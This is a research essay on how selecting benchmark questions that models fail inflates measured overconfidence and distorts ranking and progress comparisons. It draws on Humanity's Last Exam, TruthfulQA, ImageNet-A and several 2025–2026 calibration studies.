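The screening rejected about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts because the models did too well on them. A hypothetical model might state 81% confidence on every attempt, answer all of those 57,000 correctly and miss the other 13,000. It would be almost perfectly calibrated across all the attempts, but its calibration error on the questions that passed would be 81 percentage points. In principle, the screening can produce an error as large as the ones in the *Nature* paper even when a model isn't overconfident across all the attempts.

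However, filtering can't quite explain all of o1's overconfidence. Because o1 was one of the screening models, it must have missed nearly all of the 13,000 questions that passed, so it was right on at most about 81% of the attempts. That limit rises to about 86% if o1 made every lucky guess the multiple-choice rule allowed and multiple-choice questions were as common at that stage as in the final set. Its mean confidence on HLE was 93%. If it was at least as confident on the rejected attempts, which were mostly easier for the models, it was overconfident by at least 7 points before any filtering.

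That is a lower limit, and the true figure could be much higher. The screening rejected a question if any one of the models solved it (or if two did, for multiple choice), so o1 may also have missed many of the rejected questions. The most useful missing evidence is each model's confidence and accuracy on those 57,000 attempts. Even these data wouldn't represent ordinary use, because the contributors were trying from the start to write questions the models would get wrong.

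Screening may also partly explain why confidence had little to do with accuracy on HLE. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 30% of those it gives with 30% confidence, and always gives the same answer to the same question. If the builders keep only the questions it misses, its accuracy is zero at both confidence levels, so its confidence no longer predicts accuracy as it did on the original questions. This applies most directly to o1, which the builders used for screening. They didn't use o3, but it probably shares some of o1's failures.

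### Should the models have noticed?

The standard HLE prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It doesn't mention that the builders kept questions because several leading models had failed them. Anyone who knew this would have a good reason to lower their confidence, whatever the question was about. It seems unfair to call a model that sees only the question badly calibrated for not using information that the builders withheld.

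But many of the questions are recognizably difficult. A model that has never encountered the anatomy of a hummingbird's tail should be able to tell that it is guessing the number of tendons, and that the guess is probably wrong because the question isn't multiple choice. A model that states 90% confidence on such questions would be calibrated only if it answered about 90% of similar, unfiltered questions correctly. That seems unlikely for the models from 2024, at least on the most obscure subjects, though it is more plausible for mathematics problems that look routine but contain a trap.

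The models were less confident on the harder HLE questions than on GSM8k, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy. For o1, accuracy fell by 88 points and confidence by 7. For o4-mini, the falls were 79 and 22 points. Han and colleagues take the lower confidence as evidence that the models aren't completely uncalibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that models can recognise some kinds of ignorance. On questions meant to be unknowable, models usually stated 25% confidence, the lowest level available. They were right far more often than that, so they were underconfident. Models may recognise their ignorance more easily on these questions than on those in HLE, which have answers and often seem open to step-by-step reasoning. A model can follow a plausible argument to the wrong answer without reaching a point where it obviously lacks the knowledge to continue.

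Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same questions twice, once with the standard prompt and once with an explanation of how the builders chose them. If its confidence fell to roughly its accuracy, the original error would mostly reflect what the model hadn't been told. That explanation would be much weaker if its confidence barely changed. Researchers could also ask the model to estimate how many of 50 answers it got right, as Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their students, to see whether its estimate, like theirs, is lower than its confidence in single answers implies.

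Such a test is harder to interpret for newer models because the questions have been public since early 2025, along with many reports that models do badly on them. A model that has learned to recognise HLE questions could state low confidence for that reason alone, and its lower calibration error wouldn't carry over to equally difficult questions from other sources.

### Later models and a harder exam

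None of the four screening models in the *Nature* paper's table answered more than 8% of the final questions correctly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed scores of 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for its Claude Opus 5. These models now correctly answer most of the questions that the best models of 2024 got wrong. The builders selected questions that the earlier models failed, but those failures now predict a leading model's errors less well. The original screening should therefore distort a leading model's measured calibration less than it distorted GPT-4o's.

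Some of the improvement may be specific to the exam. The *Nature* paper lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the questions. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) compares optimising for leaderboards to cramming.

Newer versions are already replacing the original HLE. Artificial Analysis now classes it as a legacy test on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026, in its current index. Scale Labs listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on HLE-Diamond in October, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has reached 80.2%.

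The builders also maintain HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions so that researchers can switch to it once models approach the highest score that errors in the original allow. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set for the September 17, 2026 release. Scale Labs doesn't explain how the builders decided which questions were easy. If they used current models' answers, they filtered the exam again, this time against much stronger models.

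Choosing questions that models get wrong could raise calibration errors without any change in the models. Suppose the builders swapped 200 questions that November's leading model gets right for 200 that it gets wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 54.8% to 46.8%. If its confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would rise from 39 to about 47.

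## How well calibrated are language models on questions not chosen for failure?

To find out whether people were really overconfident, psychologists gave them questions that nobody had picked for being hard or surprising. Several groups have tested language models on comparable questions, taken from exams, web searches, life tables and prediction markets. Some of these questions are very difficult, but none were chosen because a language model had got them wrong.

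### Six question sets

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1's gap was 85 points.

The averages below give each of the 11 models equal weight. We calculated them from the paper's results for the individual models.

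| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25 points |
| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | 17 points |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7 points |
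| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a college entrance test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |

The average gap is seven points if all six sets count equally, and five without HaluEval. There is a good case for leaving HaluEval out, because the models didn't answer its questions. They were shown an answer, told it was their own and asked how likely it was to be right. The results measure how well models spot planted errors, which is a different skill from judging their own answers.

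The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models got 95–97% of the puzzles right. Three of them were overconfident by one to four points, and the fourth, o3, was underconfident by 15. The other seven got 37% right on average but stated 78% confidence, a gap of 41 points. The puzzles come from a test for law school applicants, so models can be very overconfident even on questions that weren't chosen to target their weaknesses. However, these results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped any that at least one model hadn't answered in a usable format.

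BoolQ is the closest of the six to ordinary use because its questions come from real Google searches. Ten of the 11 models were overconfident on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence, for example, was 99%, but its accuracy was 85%. Some of those errors may be disputable, since the people who wrote the answer key could read a Wikipedia passage that the models didn't have.

On the science and reading questions, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. Accuracy was so high that confidence could not have exceeded it by much.

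### Predicting when people will die

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject.

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25.
2. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
3. The researchers work out the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables.

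If the model guesses age k and the allowed error is r years, the true probability is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, given the age they have already reached, and q_i is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before their next birthday.

The best possible guesses would have had an average probability of 56.8% of being close enough, and all but one model came within four percentage points of that. The models' confidence was much less accurate than their guesses. When the guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

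Filtering can't have produced the 25 points of overconfidence on LifeEval's hardest level, because the researchers generated the questions from combinations of sex, age and allowed error, without looking at any model's answers. Bad luck can't have produced it either, because LifeEval compares confidence with a true probability instead of a run of right and wrong answers. When a test uses right and wrong answers, even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident if it scores badly by chance.

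The models also had all the information needed to judge that the question was hard, since a guess is less likely to be right to within one year than to within 20. They lowered their confidence, but not by enough. The overall gap of seven points is less informative, because it depends on how many questions of each difficulty the researchers included.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Michael and colleagues classed six of the models as chat models and five as reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, the two groups made almost equally good guesses, but the reasoning models were much better calibrated.

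| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 4 points | 15 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence for each 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The figure in the last row was almost 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, Anthropic's small model from 2024, which means its confidence barely changed with question difficulty.

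Some models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, check the responses for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found strong evidence in only three responses from the two Claude reasoning models, and their calibration errors were still 4 and 6 points, compared with 27 for Claude Haiku 3. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage.

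The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. On the logic puzzles, two models classed as reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, got fewer than half right and were badly overconfident, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, got 97% right. *Beyond calibration* (an October 2026 study, not the earlier paper on grouping loss with the same main title) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated on logic problems after solving them than before.

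### Predicting the news

Questions about the future are a useful check because nobody can choose them for their surprising answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests five models on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models. On this test, called KalshiBench, Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

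The larger errors are probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. It must have answered "no" to many of them, since only 40% resolved "yes" and it got 65% right. So it seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The "accuracy" in Nel's calibration table is the share of questions that resolved "yes", which averages 40% for GPT-5.2, so a confident and correct "no" would count as a large error.

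Nel also reports each model's mean confidence in its chosen answer, which gives a more reliable comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

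With 300 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about five points, so Claude Opus 4.5 may not have been overconfident, but the other four models probably were.

Nel is also troubled that the models were 69–80% confident on average in their wrong predictions, but this average alone doesn't show miscalibration. Looking only at wrong answers is the most extreme way to filter for failure. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who states 70% every time is 70% confident in all its wrong predictions.

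Market questions are selected too, and few are easy to predict, because an exchange has little reason to list an event whose outcome everyone expects. Sport made up 28% of the sample and politics 18%, and all the questions resolved within 46 days. Nel allowed at most two questions from any recurring series. The results show how models forecast the events people were betting on that autumn, and those events may be harder to predict than most things a user would ask about.

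### Newer models on a private test

Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private. They cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model has no way of knowing. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each answered every question three times. Calibration errors ranged from 6.7 points for GPT-5 to 34.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that answered 55% of the questions correctly.

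The calibration of Anthropic's and Google's larger models improved. Claude Opus 4.1 had a calibration error of 12 points, Opus 4.5 had 14 and Opus 4.6 had 7. Google's error fell from 20 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an error of 5 points.

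Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 9 points on ffrench-Constant's questions and 51 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the difference comes from accuracy, which was 83% on ffrench-Constant's questions and 46% on the exam. Judging by its exam results, Gemini seems to have stated roughly 97% confidence on every exam question. If it had done the same on ffrench-Constant's questions, its error would have been 14 points.

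Some recent models did not look very overconfident on these questions. But the questions are deliberately awkward, so the results don't measure how often models are overconfident in ordinary use.

### The same model on different questions

Comparing the same model's calibration on two sets of questions removes the effect of differences between models. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on standard tasks and hard tasks. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and the hard tasks came from benchmarks that still challenge leading models, including Humanity's Last Exam. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with accuracy.

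| Model | Overconfidence, standard tasks | Overconfidence, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.5 points | 19.6 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 points | 34.0 points |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 10.8 points | 37.2 points |

Overconfidence was 22 to 26 points higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The hard group includes both filtered questions and questions that are simply difficult, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from filtering.

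Trivia allows a closer comparison, because TriviaQA and SimpleQA both ask for short factual answers. Trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions for other people, while SimpleQA's writers screened theirs against OpenAI's models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) measured a calibration error of 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 on TriviaQA. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on SimpleQA, including DeepSeek-R1, and none had an error below 49 points. Filtering probably explains some of this difference, but SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure, and the two studies asked for confidence in different ways.

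Wu and colleagues also tested the models on two question sets not filtered against any model. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had calibration errors near zero. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o got only 11.7% right and was extremely overconfident. They score a right answer at its stated confidence s, and a wrong one at s + ln(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches 1. GPT-4o averaged −5.06, about what it would have scored by stating 99.9% confidence every time. So a gap between confidence and accuracy as large as those on Humanity's Last Exam can occur without filtering, if the questions are hard enough and the model's confidence doesn't fall.

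Large calibration gaps also appear on easier material. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about Wikipedia tables, and GPT-4o's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.234. Both measures equal the error rate when a model states 100% confidence every time, so GPT-4o was probably almost certain of nearly every answer and right about 77% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 show the same pattern, with error rates of about 30%. Strict grading explains a little of this, since 8–9% of these two models' wrong answers were marked wrong because of their format.

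Conversely, a filtered benchmark doesn't always produce a high calibration error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured confidence from the probabilities that models gave to their own words. Qwen3 30B's calibration error was 10 points on HellaSwag, which Zellers and colleagues had filtered against BERT, and 18 points on the unfiltered TriviaQA. This fits the theory, since the failures of a model as weak as BERT are a poor guide to the failures of a model that gets 87% of HellaSwag right.

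Comparing TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit popular misconceptions, with TriviaQA should help show how adversarial questions affect calibration. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that models are confidently wrong on TruthfulQA, but their figures don't support this well. GPT-4o's error in stated confidence was lower on TruthfulQA (16 points) than on TriviaQA (31 points). For Llama 3.1 8B, one method gave a calibration error of 0.363 and a Brier score of 0.134 on TruthfulQA. The Brier score is barely above the square of the calibration error (0.132), which leaves almost no room for a mix of right and wrong answers, so nearly all the answers must have been graded the same way. Another of the paper's measures, which averages the error rate as the least confident answers are removed, was only 0.001, which suggests they were graded correct. If so, the model was underconfident, and we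 can learn little about adversarial questions from the comparison.

The trivia test in *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) goes further than filtering on failure. Each question is a series of clues that get easier, and the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They were told to keep the model wrong until near the end and encouraged to write clues that drew confident wrong guesses. *GRACE* finds that people are generally better calibrated than models. But the question writers had looked for overconfidence in a model while making sure that people could follow the clues, so we would expect models to do worse on this test even if people were no better calibrated on ordinary trivia.

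### Does a model's confidence reflect its own knowledge?

A model could be well calibrated on ordinary questions just by recognising which ones are usually hard for language models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' judgements of their own ability also reflect their individual strengths and weaknesses. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and recorded a yes or no for each question.

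The models largely rated the same factual questions as hard, and differed mainly in how often they predicted they could answer. When one model predicted it could answer a question and another predicted it couldn't, the first was barely more likely to do better. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.04 on general-knowledge questions and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics. It rose to 0.07 on another mathematics set only because some reasoning models solved the problem before predicting whether they could.

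Moran and Whiting also asked representative models the same question about their ability 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average answer across all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 using the group average and 0.62 using the model's own answers.

On the general-knowledge questions, the models' shared sense of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with their actual performance, but this fell to 0.23 when the researchers excluded questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers most correlations, even between two good measures of difficulty. The study also used only yes-or-no confidence, so it can't show whether a model would have stated 60% on one question and 90% on another.

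*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar limit with a graduate economics exam. Models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Their ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely matched their own success. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on the problems they had rated as easy.

These findings help explain why models can look reasonably calibrated on ordinary questions and much worse on filtered ones. A model that judges questions only by how hard they look will state the same confidence on some questions it nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong. This variation in accuracy lets filtering distort a calibration score.

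### How much overconfidence is left?

Most of the models from 2024 and 2025 were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 points on the searches and market questions, and by far more on hard logic and mathematics. They were underconfident on easy science and reading. Filtering therefore isn't the only reason models look overconfident, but gaps of 80 points are unlikely outside benchmarks as hard as Humanity's Last Exam.

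The remaining miscalibration depends on what people ask, so no single number describes it. In the results of Michael and colleagues, the models would have been overconfident by 10 points for a user whose questions were half science and half logic puzzles. With four science questions for every logic puzzle, the overall gap would have been less than one point, although the models would still have been overconfident by 25 points on the puzzles.

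None of these studies drew its questions at random from what people ask AI systems, and none included the models that led Humanity's Last Exam in late 2026. Their results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 suggest that the remaining overconfidence may be smaller in newer models, but those results come from 200 unusual questions.

Real use also differs in the tools models have. *Look It Up* (2025) tested models with and without web search. They were reasonably well calibrated without it. Search increased their accuracy but increased their confidence more, and all of them became overconfident.

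## Do filtered benchmarks misstate capability gaps, rankings and progress?

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly, their errors are independent, and A always gives the same answer to the same question. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 80%. These scores alone would make B look far more capable, although the two models are equally accurate on the full pool.

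Filtering can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose A's successor, C, correctly answers every question A got right and half of those A got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the questions A missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

Filtering can change the gap between two models because a model loses more accuracy on the kept items the higher its covariance with the adversary. If the adversary is right 80% of the time, a model with a ten-point lead loses that lead when its covariance is 0.02 higher than the other model's. C is the best model on the pool, but it scores 30 points below B on the benchmark because it shares more of A's failures. C's covariance with A is 0.08, and B's is zero.

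### Filtering the same tests with 18 models

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters for real models. They used MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which test common sense with multiple-choice questions. None of these datasets had been filtered against a model. They filtered each evaluation set with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and scored all 18 models on every filtered version. The models date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment is still unusually thorough.

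Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. Guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

The order of the models also depended on the choice of adversary, especially for MNLI and SNLI. With strong adversaries, all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45% on these two datasets, so a few items could change a model's rank. If 1,000 items remained, a model that got 40% right would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread evenly over ten points would be only 0.6 points apart. Some rankings were fragile even before filtering, since the seven best models on the full MNLI set were within two points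 of each other. The same seven models were spread over 13 points on Cosmos QA, where stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though not in a consistent order.

Random error doesn't explain what happened when a model was its own adversary. Nearly every model lost several places in the ranking on the version filtered with the same pretrained model, and none gained any. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no places to lose. Phang and colleagues had trained the adversary and the tested copy separately, on different amounts of data, so the penalty carried over between two models that only shared a starting point. (AFLite also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed, which makes small differences in score even harder to interpret.)

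Phang and colleagues found similar signs in smaller tests on questions that people had written against a live model. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, about half of the models performed at chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. On the second and third rounds, most were at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary for those rounds, was again well below chance. AdversarialQA, a reading test with separate sets of questions written against three models, was harder for every model when the adversary was stronger. Stronger models still did better, so filtering hadn't removed all the information about capability. They draw only cautious conclusions from these two datasets because there were so few adversaries to compare.

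### Hard sentences and easier ones

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) allows a more current comparison. It tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote the sentences with an app that tried each one on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The linguists earned money only for sentences that at least two models misclassified. Other linguists then checked the sentences without seeing which models had misclassified them.

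This left 110 to 140 valid sentences per language. The builders kept the hardest 50 with an error and the hardest 50 without one, with small adjustments to balance sentence length. The share of valid sentences kept rose with the number of models, out of five, that they had fooled: 9% for none, 33% for one, 62% for two, 81% for three, and 95% for four or five.

Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 valid sentences that they hadn't selected. They scored both sets with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are no better than chance, and −1 if every answer is wrong.

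| Model | Unselected sentences | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

When half of the sentences contain an error, a model that scores 0.36 judged at most 68% of them correctly, and a model that scores 0.94 judged at most 97% correctly. All five models were good at spotting bad grammar in the unselected sentences. The benchmark scores alone would suggest that even the best models are poor at it, and that GPT-5.4 is worse than random guessing.

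The gaps between the models changed too. GPT-5.5 scored half as high as Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark, but about the same as it on the unselected sentences. GPT-5.4 was last on both sets, so the selection alone doesn't explain its weakness.

The unselected sentences are less representative than Burkert and colleagues suggest when they call them typical errors. They included only sentences that had fooled at most one of the five models, which makes this set easier than the full pool. The linguists wrote all the sentences to trick models, so even the full pool would be a poor sample of the grammar mistakes people make. The two columns show how much the score depends on the selection, but neither estimates how well a model would check someone's letters.

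The builders kept the companies' flagship models off the five-model panel so the test wouldn't target the weaknesses of the models at the top of the leaderboard. To check whether this had worked, they rescored every model on sentences that would have qualified without the panel member from its own family. Compared with other models, Meta's gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. The xAI models on the leaderboard, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, weren't on the panel, so their penalty seems to come from their relation to the panel member Grok 4.1 Fast.

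Google's models gained only 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its failures may poorly predict those of OpenAI's 2026 models. The penalty for being related to an adversary therefore varies, and benchmark builders can measure it if they record which models failed each item.

### Why scores near zero can rise quickly

ImageNet-A shows how filtering affects how much progress models appear to make. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built this test by downloading labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and keeping those that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, mislabelled. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared image models' accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

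The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, because there are 200 possible labels). Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered against a model, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models recovered it more slowly.

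A simple model explains the bend. Suppose a stronger model always answers everything that a weaker one answers, and some more. Let a be the adversary's accuracy on the pool and m the tested model's. The builder keeps the share 1 − a that the adversary missed, so

accuracy on the kept items = 0 if m ≤ a, and (m − a) / (1 − a) if m > a

Suppose a benchmark keeps only the items an adversary model gets wrong, and a stronger model's errors are always a subset of a weaker model's. A model no better than the adversary then scores zero. For a better model, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the unfiltered pool adds 1 / (1 − a) points on the benchmark, where a is the adversary's accuracy on the pool. If the adversary is right 90% of the time, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the pool goes from 0% to 50% on the benchmark. Real models' errors don't overlap this neatly, and if they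 were independent of the adversary's, the expected benchmark score would rise point for point with pool accuracy.

In this simple case, the filtered score is useful because it measures the share of the adversary's errors that the newer model has eliminated. Halving the error rate is a considerable improvement, and accuracy on the pool can make it look small. But a reader who takes filtered scores as measures of general ability would wrongly conclude that models had gone from answering no questions correctly to answering half of them.

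The filtered score also leaves out new errors. In the example of models A and B, B fixes 160 of A's 200 errors but makes 160 new ones on questions A answered correctly. If B had been released a year after A, the benchmark would show 80 points of progress, even though both models make 200 errors on the full pool.

This arithmetic helps interpret the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where about 13,000 of 70,000 attempted questions passed the screening. Suppose one model solved all the rejected questions and none of those that passed, while a later model solved all the rejected questions and 55% of those that passed. The later model would score 55 points higher on the questions that passed, but its accuracy on all the attempted questions would be 92%, compared with 81% for the earlier model. It would still make fewer than half as many errors. The real screening used several models, so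 this example only illustrates the scale of the effect.

Filtering isn't necessarily the cause of a fast rise in scores, since models can also improve quickly on unfiltered tests. But fast early gains on a filtered benchmark are weak evidence of a sudden jump in capability. BERT's large gain on SWAG two months after the test came out is another example. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models that existed at the time.

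### Were larger models less truthful?

Filtering can also affect the trend across model sizes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported that the largest language models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better. Its questions invite common misconceptions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues argued that larger models are better at imitating human text, including the false beliefs in it.

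TruthfulQA used the largest GPT-3 model to filter some of its questions. The first set was written to include questions that some people would get wrong, and removing those the model consistently answered correctly left 437. Another 380 questions were then written using lessons from the first set, without being tested on the model. The paper gives scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones, from which the score on the 437 filtered questions can be calculated.

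| GPT-3 model (number of parameters) | All questions | Filtered questions (calculated) | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The scores are average ratings of how true the answers were, from 0 to 1. From the smallest model to the largest, the score fell by 0.14 on the filtered questions and 0.09 on the unfiltered ones. The largest model was clearly the worst on the filtered questions, but it scored slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered ones. That difference is too small to be reliable with 380 questions. Filtering therefore exaggerated the decline, but most of it remained on the unfiltered questions.

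GPT-Neo/J, a similar model family from another developer, showed much the same pattern, although Lin and colleagues hadn't filtered the questions against it. Its largest model scored about 15 points lower than its smallest on the filtered questions and about 10 points lower on the unfiltered ones. Lin and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that the questions test more than GPT-3's peculiarities. This is reasonable, but the steeper fall on the filtered questions suggests that the two families also shared some of the weaknesses the filter targeted.

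TruthfulQA has stronger evidence that the wording of its questions didn't cause larger models to score worse. When one to three words in each question were changed to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

However, the 380 unfiltered questions are not a random sample. Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing which questions had fooled GPT-3, and expected models to get them wrong. A trend on these questions therefore doesn't show that larger models told more falsehoods in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues also warn that the questions didn't come from a deployed system, so results on them could overstate or understate such a system's truthfulness.

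The scoring rule also raised the small models' scores. It counted answers such as "no comment" as true, along with true but irrelevant answers. When Lin and colleagues counted only answers that were both true and informative, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 14% and the largest 18%. The largest model made more false statements partly because it made more statements that addressed the question.

The trend didn't last either. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest models in several later families did better than somewhat smaller ones, though the gains from size alone were slow. Training on human preferences and access to a web browser helped more. Larger models tended to be less truthful in several model families on one set of questions in 2021, but this wasn't a general law about scale.

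### A harder test that nobody intended

Selection can lower scores even when builders are trying to match an existing benchmark. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, to find out whether years of improvement had come from fitting models to the original test. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, which seemed a large drop for a faithful copy.

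Recht's team had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed each photograph to about ten people and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it matched its label. Then they chose new photographs with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the old ones.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in this step. Ten people give only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is, so some photographs score too high. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates were a mixed collection from the web. A high score was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a new photograph than for an original one.

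They compare this to matching coins from two piles, one where every coin always lands heads and one where every coin is fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads all ten times. Those coins match the rigged ones so far, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

In a simplified version of the problem, a share n / (n + α + β) of the photographs in the new test set has the intended clarity, and the rest are like the unselected candidates. Here n is the number of people who judge each photograph, and α and β describe how much clarity varies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten judges and 91% with forty, but no finite number of judges would bring it to 100%.

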